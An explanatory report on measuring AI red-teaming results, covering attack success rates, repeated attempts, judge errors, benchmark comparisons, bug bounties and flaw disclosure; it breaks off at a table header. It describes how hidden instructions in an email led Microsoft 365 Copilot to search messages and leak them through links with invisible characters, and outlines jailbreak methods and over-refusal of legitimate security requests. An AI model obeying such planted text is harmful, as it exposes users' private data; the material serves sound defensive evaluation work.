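| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade, with or without safeguards | 0% at 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Shade, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Shade, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Several | Later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at 1 attempt, 2.0% at 15 |
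| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 and tool use cover the same model and type of surface, yet one single-attempt rate is nearly eight times the other. The benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked on some model, while the competition counted every failed draft. In most scenarios, the competition also required the agent to hide the harm. If the choice of attacks and scoring can make this much difference on one surface, it could also explain a similar difference between two surfaces.

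The results for Opus 4.6 are stronger evidence of a difference between coding and computer use. The same kind of automated attacker never succeeded within 200 attempts in coding, but usually did in computer use. An owner who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that operates a screen. But the tests also differed in other ways. The coding agent worked in a constrained setting with terminal tools, and the scenarios had different tasks and different places to hide an instruction. A controlled comparison would give both agents the same task, information and permissions, then expose them to the same attacks.

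Anthropic's browser test comes closer to an experiment, because the attacker and the models stayed the same while the safeguards changed. Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The improved safeguards cut the success rate by 80 to 86 per cent for all four models. With them, 2.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against Haiku 4.5, a small model, compared with 8.0 per cent against the larger Opus 4.5 without them. An operator's choice of safeguards could therefore matter more than the size of the model.

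The benefit depended on the quality of the safeguards, as the previous version lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. Anthropic built both the safeguards and the attacker, so an outsider with other methods might succeed more often. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, an attacker still had a better than even chance of succeeding within 200 attempts with safeguards in place.

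How a model handles harmful requests also depends on the system prompt. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled them better on claude.ai, its public chat site, than through the API without a system prompt. It attributes the improvement to safety instructions in the site's prompt. A company that builds on the API and writes its own prompt can't assume the site's results apply to its product.

Opus 5 seems much harder to attack than its predecessors. On the later Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is also impressive, but that result is compatible with up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios being vulnerable. OpenAI's own attacker had succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4 per cent of the time in a different set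 of scenarios, which is another reason not to judge a model by one attacker.

### Testers who are wrong about the context

A test can also mislead when its setting differs from real use in ways the testers haven't noticed. In the Gray Swan successor, 4.8 per cent of attack attempts succeeded in tool-use scenarios, compared with 2.5 per cent in coding scenarios. The organisers based the coding scenarios on genuine transcripts from coding programs, while a language model invented some of the tool results. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the genuine transcripts looked more like the models' safety training. If so, part of the apparent weakness in tool use may come from the artificial material, and an agent reading a company's real email might resist more attacks.

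Models may also act differently when they recognise they are being tested. A team can reduce this risk by copying the form of real documents and conversations and checking a sample of results against logs from the finished product.

Testers can make the opposite mistake and treat a real setting as a simulation. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. Anthropic and Meta attributed this to misconfigured test environments. A tester who believes a network is sealed may permit attacks that nobody would permit on the open internet, and then record them as part of an exercise. Before a test starts, someone should try to reach outside systems from inside the environment, because the written plan only describes how the environment is supposed to work.

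### How a hidden instruction took data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and documents, had a weakness very like the one in the invented office assistant. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described his attack on Copilot in *Microsoft Copilot: From Prompt Injection to Exfiltration of Personal Information* (2024), and it is one of the real cases that Dziemian and colleagues cite.

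The attacker sent the victim an email, or shared a document, that contained instructions for Copilot. When the victim asked Copilot about it, the instructions made the assistant search for other messages, such as one with a login code. Copilot then wrote their contents into a link using characters that computers can read but screens don't display. The link looked normal to the victim, but clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker's server.

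Several parts of the product had to work together for this to succeed, and a change to any of them could have stopped it.

| Part of the product | What it contributed | A change that would stop this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email and shared documents | Let a stranger put text in front of the model | Keep outsiders' text away from the assistant |
| Model | Obeyed the text and encoded the stolen data | Train it to ignore such instructions reliably |
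| Search tool | Fetched other messages without asking the user | Require approval for searches that the user didn't request |
| Display | Passed on characters that nobody could see | Remove invisible characters from replies |
| Links | Could lead to any website | Allow links only to trusted sites |

Some of these changes are more reliable than others. Training would have to work against every wording an attacker might try, whereas a short program can remove invisible characters every time. An attacker could still put the data into the link in visible form, but the victim would be more likely to notice. Restricting links would stop both versions, though it would inconvenience users who need links to other sites.

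For the attack to work, the victim also had to ask Copilot about the poisoned message and then click the link. Those two steps lower the chance of success, but employees have little reason to distrust a link from their company's own assistant. Microsoft had fixed the problem by the time Rehberger published the details in August 2024, and he observed that Copilot no longer displayed such links.

Copilot did not need permission to send email for any of this. Even if the owner of the office assistant withdrew that permission, the merger messages could still leak through a link, so a red team has to check every way information can leave the product.

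## When two attack success rates can be compared

Gray Swan's benchmark and its competition gave very different single-attempt attack success rates for Opus 4.5 on tool use. Both rates may be accurate, but neither can be used to check the other. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask what two success rates must have in common to support a claim that one system is safer, or one attack more effective, than another.

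*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), a workshop paper by the same researchers, argued that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows comparisons that meet two conditions.

### What a success rate estimates

Suppose 65 per cent of the patients who take a new drug in a trial survive for three years, compared with 40 per cent of those who take the old one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat each figure as an estimate of the survival rate in the wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. If the trial had measured two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part.

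An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate too. Chouldechova and colleagues define its estimand by means of a threat model with three parts, written (s, D, C). The success criteria s give 1 if a response to a harmful request is truly unwanted, and 0 otherwise. The distribution D says which harmful requests the claim is about and how common each one is. The conditions C cover the attacker's access, resources and information. For a single attempt, the estimand α is the probability that s gives 1 when someone draws a request P from D and sends it to the system L under the conditions C:

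α = P( s(L(P); P) = 1 )

Nobody can observe α directly, so a team has to use a judge J in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

For the office assistant, s might require a message about the merger to leave the company. D might cover everything a stranger would want the assistant to do, and C might let the stranger send a few emails without seeing the replies. A competition that lets attackers read the whole conversation has a different C, so it estimates a different α even if the tasks are the same.

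The first condition for comparing two ASRs is conceptual coherence, meaning the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim in question. The second is measurement validity, meaning each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A team can meet the second condition and still learn nothing useful, for example by defining a failure as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and counting such responses perfectly.

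Running the same test on both systems doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. If a developer trains its next model on the test questions, they no longer measure the same thing. The tests also don't always have to be identical. A company comparing toxic language in English and French needs separate test material for each language, with the same definition of toxicity.

### Best of 392 against a single attempt

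The number of attempts is an easy way to change the estimand without noticing. Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success, as with the hundred emails to the office assistant, is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that works on 1 per cent of tries (p = 0.01) has a 98 per cent success rate if the attacker gets 392 independent tries (K = 392) and needs only one to work.

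In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model that is now long out of date. Their own attack left the harmful request unchanged and varied the sampling settings. They collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used 500 steps to compute a string of text to add to the request, and they then collected a single response. Their attack had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

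It may have been, but these figures can't establish it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would let GCG try 392 of the 500 strings it produced along the way.

They also reran the sampling attack with 49 responses per setting to test how much the settings mattered. On the 13B model, the average single-attempt rate stayed near 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none. These changes roughly cancel out in the single-attempt average, but a request whose chance rises from zero to 2 per cent will succeed at least once in 49 attempts 63 per cent of the time. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings can affect both rates.

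Repetition may also explain much of the success of some elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on several models, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, and compared them with plain requests sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on that model, and most had scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. But anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it succeeds more often than a plain request repeated the same number of times.

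A temperature of 2.0 is extreme. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models locally. When they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none succeeded. When they collected 100 responses to each request, 50 per cent of the requests succeeded according to a language model judge, and all of them did according to a search for refusal phrases. The 100 per cent figure is certainly too high, because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Even so, a single refusal from this old model was weak evidence that it would refuse the same request again.

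Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many responses each attack could use. On Vicuna-7B, another old model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per goal, and the story attack only one. With at most five responses each, the story attack led by 50 points. The change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

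Best-of-K can still be a good measure. A single attempt best represents a customer who asks an insurer's assistant a question once, but a criminal may spend an afternoon trying repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues which holds that the success rate over many attempts reflects operational risk more accurately. Two best-of-K rates can be compared only if they use the same K, ideally a number of attempts that a real attacker could make. Even then, two attacks that sample the same number of responses can require different amounts of computation, because an attack like GCG does a great deal of computing before it samples the first response.

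A team that has logged every attempt can often match the numbers afterwards. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula. If k of M logged attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With one success in 100 attempts, the chance for ten attempts is exactly 10 per cent. The formula suits attacks that repeat independent tries. It doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each reply, because the later tries are then better than the earlier ones.

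The attempts also have to differ. In part of the experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the attack sent the same text a hundred times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the hundred attempts were nearly one attempt repeated. The study recommends reporting the number of distinct responses for each goal as a share of attempts. A low share is a sign that a best-of-100 label overstates the effort behind the attack.

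### The same average from different weaknesses

Two systems can have the same properly measured single-attempt success rate and still differ in an important way. For example, a hypothetical System A might always fail on one-fifth of the attackers' goals and never on the rest, while System B fails one time in five on every goal.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
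| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | Nearly 100% |

A one-shot test doesn't distinguish these systems, and a best-of-50 test makes A look five times safer. Whether A is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one of the goals on which A's defenses always fail will get it from A on the first try. If the owner blocks accounts after one failed attack, the same person would probably be caught or give up before getting it from B. Someone with unlimited tries can get anything from B.

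The figures for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark lie between these extremes. The table compares the rates The Decoder reports with two simple calculations. One assumes that every attempt has the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success. The other assumes that attacks work 7.5 per cent of the time in 63 per cent of the scenarios and never work in the others.

| Attempts | Reported | Equal odds everywhere | Some scenarios closed |
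|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that an attack has the same odds of success in every scenario gives a fair approximation at ten attempts, but a very poor one at a hundred. The gap suggests that the odds vary greatly between scenarios, and that these attacks rarely or never work in a large minority of them, though three figures are too few to rule out other explanations. The attempts may also be related, because if one of the benchmark's attacks fails in a scenario, similar attacks will probably fail there too. Someone who invented a new kind of attack might succeed in scenarios where a hundred old ones had failed.

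*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, which allows each request its own chance of success. The predicted success rate then rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every request had the same chance, and a team can use the model to estimate the rate for many attempts from a test with few. But a Beta distribution that matches the first two Opus 4.5 figures predicts roughly 85 per cent at a hundred attempts, well above the reported 63. An owner who needs the rate at a hundred attempts should therefore measure it directly if possible.

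Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when it operates a computer. Each attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success. If that chance were the same in every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. That equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later computer-use tests. If the earlier test also had 14, every attempt failed in three of them, and one more or one fewer successful scenario would have changed the result by about seven percentage points.

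In the test of Opus 4.8, which setting looked safer depended on whether successes were counted by attempt or by scenario. When the model could reason at length before acting, 7.14 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios. Without the extra reasoning, 6.21 per cent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 9 scenarios. A difference of two scenarios in 14 could easily be due to chance, so the test found no clear difference between the settings.

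Attack success rates cause more confusion when they are quoted outside the documents that explain them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* has a table that gives single-attempt success rates in coding as 4.7 per cent for Opus 4.5, 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 before a patch, and 5 per cent for the older o1. But the Opus figure is for tool use. In Anthropic's separate coding test, the single-attempt rate was 0.3 or 0.7 per cent, depending on whether the model reasoned at length. The table also lists different attack methods for the different models. The figures for Opus 4.5 and o1 therefore measure different things, and their closeness doesn't show that the two models are about equally secure.

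A known mismatch doesn't always ruin a comparison. On the later Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. These would normally make the other models look better, so the mismatch can't explain why Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and may even have narrowed the gap. Anthropic warns against a direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model, which would tend to make it look worse.

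### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction α of the responses are real successes, and the judge flags TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are not, and it flags FPR of them. So the expected result is

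expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how the same judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different, even if the judge is right equally often on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.60 | 0.46 |

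Correcting for the error rates would remove the false difference of 14 points, whereas more test prompts would only make it look more certain. Rearranging the formula gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which equals 0.50 for both systems. To make this correction, a team needs people to label a sample of responses from each system separately, because error rates averaged over both systems would remove only part of the gap.

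False positives matter most when attacks rarely work, as with the best models of 2026. Suppose that 1 per cent of attacks on a model truly succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is then 5.9 per cent, almost six times the true rate. Repeated attempts make the error larger. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags one response in a hundred, a best-of-100 test will show a success on about 63 per cent of the goals.

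In practice, changing the judge has reversed which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64 and 36 per cent.

The largest gap between the two success rates in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues came from an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three small open-weight models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0 per cent) according to the search for refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7 per cent) according to the language model used as a judge. It ranked first of eight attacks by the first measure and last by the second. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, they found that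 31 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase search counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives an attacker nothing useful.

The judges differ in which attacks they rate as successful, so one isn't simply stricter than another. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7 per cent and the science-fiction attack zero, while the language model gave the science-fiction attack 37.3 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues don't have human labels for all the responses, so they can show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

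*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people, using 6,642 human ratings of responses from five attacks on four open-weight models. Four widely used judges did little better than guessing on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. One judge was right 45 per cent of the time on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58 per cent on plain requests to a larger Gemma model. Unequal errors of this kind create false differences between systems.

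These results make the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People rated only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But whether a reported success is real depends on the borderline responses, so the finding still undermines many published rates. In one of the study's examples, an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed.

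Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. It also offers a reduced set of 41 harmful behaviours that are easier to judge, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70 per cent. The reduced set improves the measurement but changes D, the range of goals. Subtle propaganda may be among the hardest harms to judge, and a model's score on the easier set is weak evidence of whether it would produce such propaganda.

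The human raters also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. A team that counts only usable instructions as a success would find even fewer successes. The testers who told interviewers that they didn't fully trust their automatic judges had good reason.

Some judges can misgrade responses with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, when marking answers to questions, accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35 per cent of the time. That test measured correctness, not safety, so the same rate can't be assumed for safety judges. It does suggest a quick check of giving a judge some blank or meaningless replies before trusting it with real ones.

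### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Even with a perfect judge, a test doesn't measure how unsafe a model is if its requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80 per cent or more. These rates may overstate how unsafe the models were, because one of the adult content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't break the policies on any reasonable reading.

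Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. A full answer to one prompt, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly break the policy. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material for different groups, without naming a candidate, cause or group. Llama 3 asked for more information in response to some of these, and it refused the prompt about undecided voters.

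Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. With prompts like these, the figure mostly measures how willing the models were to answer ordinary questions. A comparison based on them would rank a model that refuses anything to do with politics above a more helpful one.

Success rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because there is no standard way to make prompts about different subjects equally difficult. If a model fails on 60 per cent of the prompts about fraud and 20 per cent of those about violence, the fraud prompts may have been milder. The comparison would make more sense if both sets came from what users of a real product had asked, because the two rates would then show which kind of failure happens more often in that product.

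### Six models and 1,849 cyber prompts

A comparison that the data company Scale published in November 2026 meets some of these conditions. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test of six models on 1,849 single-message prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted a response as a violation if it was suited to attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the two best were under 1 per cent.

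All six models were tested with the same prompts and the same definition of success, so their rates can be compared, but only as measures of how often each model, as its users receive it, gives usable help in reply to one message from this collection. The 44 per cent is the highest of the six rates and doesn't describe open-weight models in general.

Broader claims are harder to support because the conditions C can differ between models. Companies often run closed models behind filters, while anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Filters, rather than training, may therefore explain part of the difference between 44 and 16 per cent. The 44 per cent figure for open models may also be too low for a skilled attacker, who can edit an open model's weights to remove its refusals but cannot do this to a closed model through its public interface.

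Oathout and colleagues point out that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. The test covers neither case, because it sends a single message and gets a text reply. The ranking might hold for agents, but the experiments that gave chat models tools are a reason to check.

Chance can't explain the gap between the open model's 44 per cent and the worst closed model's 16 per cent. If the prompts are like a random sample of such requests, 44 per cent is accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points. Judging errors could explain the gap only if they differed greatly between the two models. Suppose the true rate was 16 per cent for both. To produce a rate of 44 per cent for the open model, the judge would have to flag at least a third of its harmless replies, while making no net error on the closed model.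 This is possible, since judges' error rates do vary between models, but the difference would have to be much larger than in the example of Systems A and B. The order of the two best models is less certain. Each has a rate under 1 per cent, which means at most 18 flagged replies, so a few mistakes could reverse their order. A person could check all the flagged replies for both models in an hour or two.

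A model with a low violation rate may also refuse legitimate requests, which this rate doesn't measure. Oathout and colleagues stress that most people who ask a model for help with security are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. They suggest writing four prompts on the same topic, each riskier than the last, to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. A bank's security team choosing between the two best models would need that result as well as the violation rates.

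The single percentage also counts all violations equally, although Scale's own scheme grades them by severity. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A model with few violations, all critical, could be worse than one with many medium ones.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it benefits when readers believe that models differ greatly and that the differences are hard to find without expert help. Some of the six models' developers may also be its customers. These incentives are not evidence that the figures are wrong. The large gap is more credible than the smaller differences because a rival could easily refute it with a similar set of prompts if it were wrong.

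### When one failure is enough

Many red teamers could object that they don't need a rate, because their job is to show that a failure can happen, and one convincing case is enough. Microsoft's team needed only one malicious video file to prove that an application exposed internal resources, and the owners didn't need to know how the application compared with others to fix the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues agree that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" or finds problems nobody had thought of. They direct their argument at people who use success rates to make comparisons, so the two sides disagree less than the paper's title might suggest.

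The reply doesn't remove the need for success criteria, though. If a model translates a harmful request back into English, the translation doesn't show that the attack succeeded, even if an automatic judge clearly flags it.

Rates also matter when an owner claims to have fixed a vulnerability. Suppose that a hidden instruction makes the office assistant forward a message 2 per cent of the time, and the owner changes the system prompt. Ten failed attacks in a row would then be very weak evidence of a repair, because the unchanged assistant would pass the same check 82 per cent of the time. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would take about 150 attempts.

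## How findings are recorded, rated and disclosed

The owner of the office assistant can run those 150 attempts only if whoever found the weakness wrote down exactly what they did. Software companies have decades of practice with such reports. For example, a report on the flaw in Microsoft's video application could name the outdated version of FFmpeg, attach the malicious file and recommend the secure version. Anyone who uploaded the file should get the same result until FFmpeg is updated.

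Findings about language models are harder to write up than software bugs. A prompt may work only once in fifty tries, or stop working when the operator rewrites the system prompt. There may also be no patch. A developer can train the model to resist an attack, and an operator can withdraw one of the model's permissions, but neither removes the weakness as cleanly as correcting a line of code.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is anything to report. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and its developer already knew that it sometimes made things up. The false citations still harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court. A developer who hears of such a case has to decide whether it is a new problem or falls within the known failure rate.

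### A bug bounty for one language model

At DEF CON in August 2024, McGregor and colleagues tested one way of deciding what counts as a flaw. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and replies for harmful content. A "flaw" was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. This definition required a stated purpose, so the organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately included claims that OLMo couldn't meet, and participants had two days to show that the card was wrong.

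A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged each report on its significance, its evidence and whether the behaviour it described contradicted the card. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Most reports went back to their authors after the first check, usually because they contained only one example of a well-known type of failure. One working attack is often enough to earn a software bounty, but the panel wanted evidence of a pattern, since any model that gives varying answers will occasionally give a bad one.

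This frustrated one security engineer, who kept submitting single jailbreaks. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and offered $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying the $50 award for them at the end of the day. The engineer was frustrated again, but he learned to build cases for systematic failures and left with $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

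The panel's rule suited its aim of checking whether the model card was accurate. It would suit the office assistant less well, because a single forwarded message could reveal the merger. A bounty for that product should pay for one success if the tester also reports how many attempts it took.

The panel discovered from the reports that the organisers had connected WildGuard and OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard flagged a message, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of sending a fixed refusal. The participants couldn't see this arrangement, although many of their reports reflected it. A developer who read only that OLMo had answered a harmful request might have retrained the model, even though changing the connection was the simplest fix.

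Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes a repeat of the invented citations much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check a citation probably won't read a model card, and the model still gives the same answers. The new wording is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo.

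The event's software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that failed. Spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match their data. Participants had no tool for labelling replies by hand, and McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most valuable thing they could add. The automatic scores confused people more than they helped.

### Standard reports and a shared channel

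At DEF CON, the developer's staff were in the same room as the testers and could explain what they wanted. Outside such events, a tester may not know whom to tell about a flaw. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise proposals they made with 32 co-authors to change this.

Under one proposal, testers would use a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report would also include a statistic for how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted output. This would have prevented many of the DEF CON panel's arguments.

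The proposals also include a disclosure coordination centre, which would send each report to everyone who can act on it, then publish it after a delay. Majumdar and colleagues describe how recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. In the three-product example, the model's developer and all three operators would learn that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. Without a centre, a tester who had used only the public chatbot would probably not think to tell the insurer.

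Legal protection is the third part of the plan. A company's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which good testers often need to do. Longpre and Appel ask companies to promise not to take legal action unless evidence shows that a tester broke the company's rules for research. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which has long sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms, supports extending it to AI researchers. But a promise not to sue wouldn't have helped the laboratory that OpenAI banned from its API, so testers also need a way to keep their accounts.

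Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it shows attackers how to exploit it, and the same attack may work on several companies' models. Reports take time to judge, and some need a lawyer or a chemist to assess them. A bounty can attract hundreds of near-copies of one jailbreak. Legal protection could also cover someone who wants the harmful output and claims to be doing research, although the requirement to follow the rules reduces that risk.

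Secrecy is easier to justify for a new method than for a well-known one. Dreadnode published its results on Llama Scout without coordinated disclosure, and its attacks included familiar methods such as role play and encoding. An attacker would gain less from learning that role play works than from a new string that defeats six products. A sensible rule would be to delay publishing details that give attackers something new, and to release the success rate and affected versions sooner.

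### What had changed by 2026

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. They found little agreement between the forms. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure.

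The developers' own reporting forms covered only their own systems, and the kinds of reports they accepted varied. Google sorted prompt attacks into four categories, but its vulnerability programme accepted only three of them and sent complaints about content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The most serious gap in the forms concerned deployment context. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and where the tester was, since location can determine which law applies. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. "Claude", for example, could mean any of several versions, with or without extended reasoning, used on Anthropic's website, through the API or inside another company's programming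 tool. A developer who tests the wrong combination may fail to reproduce a real weakness and close the report.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, has a single form whose later questions depend on the first answers. Six fields are compulsory. The tester can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once, including databases and developers. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had some testers try the form with flaws they had already found.

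It also covers the legal risk of saving sexual images of children as evidence, a problem that rarely arises with ordinary bug reports. In many places, possessing such images is a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who saves one may break the law. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI is the closest thing to the shared channel that the 2025 proposals describe, and an early version is available online. But it has not yet been shown to lead developers to repair more flaws, and its builders chose the criteria used to compare it with other forms. Some bounties also cover more than ordinary security bugs, including one that HackerOne supported with Anthropic. HackerOne runs bounty programmes, so it has a commercial interest in more bounties of this kind. Legal protection still depends largely on what each company promises.

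### One weakness, three severity scores

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. For ordinary software, most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score covers how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what access it needs, whether a victim has to do something, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within one system, the formula is

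base score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × (route × difficulty × access × victim's action)

rounded up to one decimal place. The values come from a fixed list. A high loss of confidentiality, for example, has an impact of 0.56 and a low loss of integrity 0.22. The newer version 4.0 replaces this formula with a table of ranked combinations, but it measures much the same things.

CVSS lets a system's owner adjust the score according to how much confidentiality or integrity matters in that system, although public databases usually list only the base score. The table applies CVSS version 3.1 to the invented weakness in the three products.

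| | Public chatbot | Insurer's assistant | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
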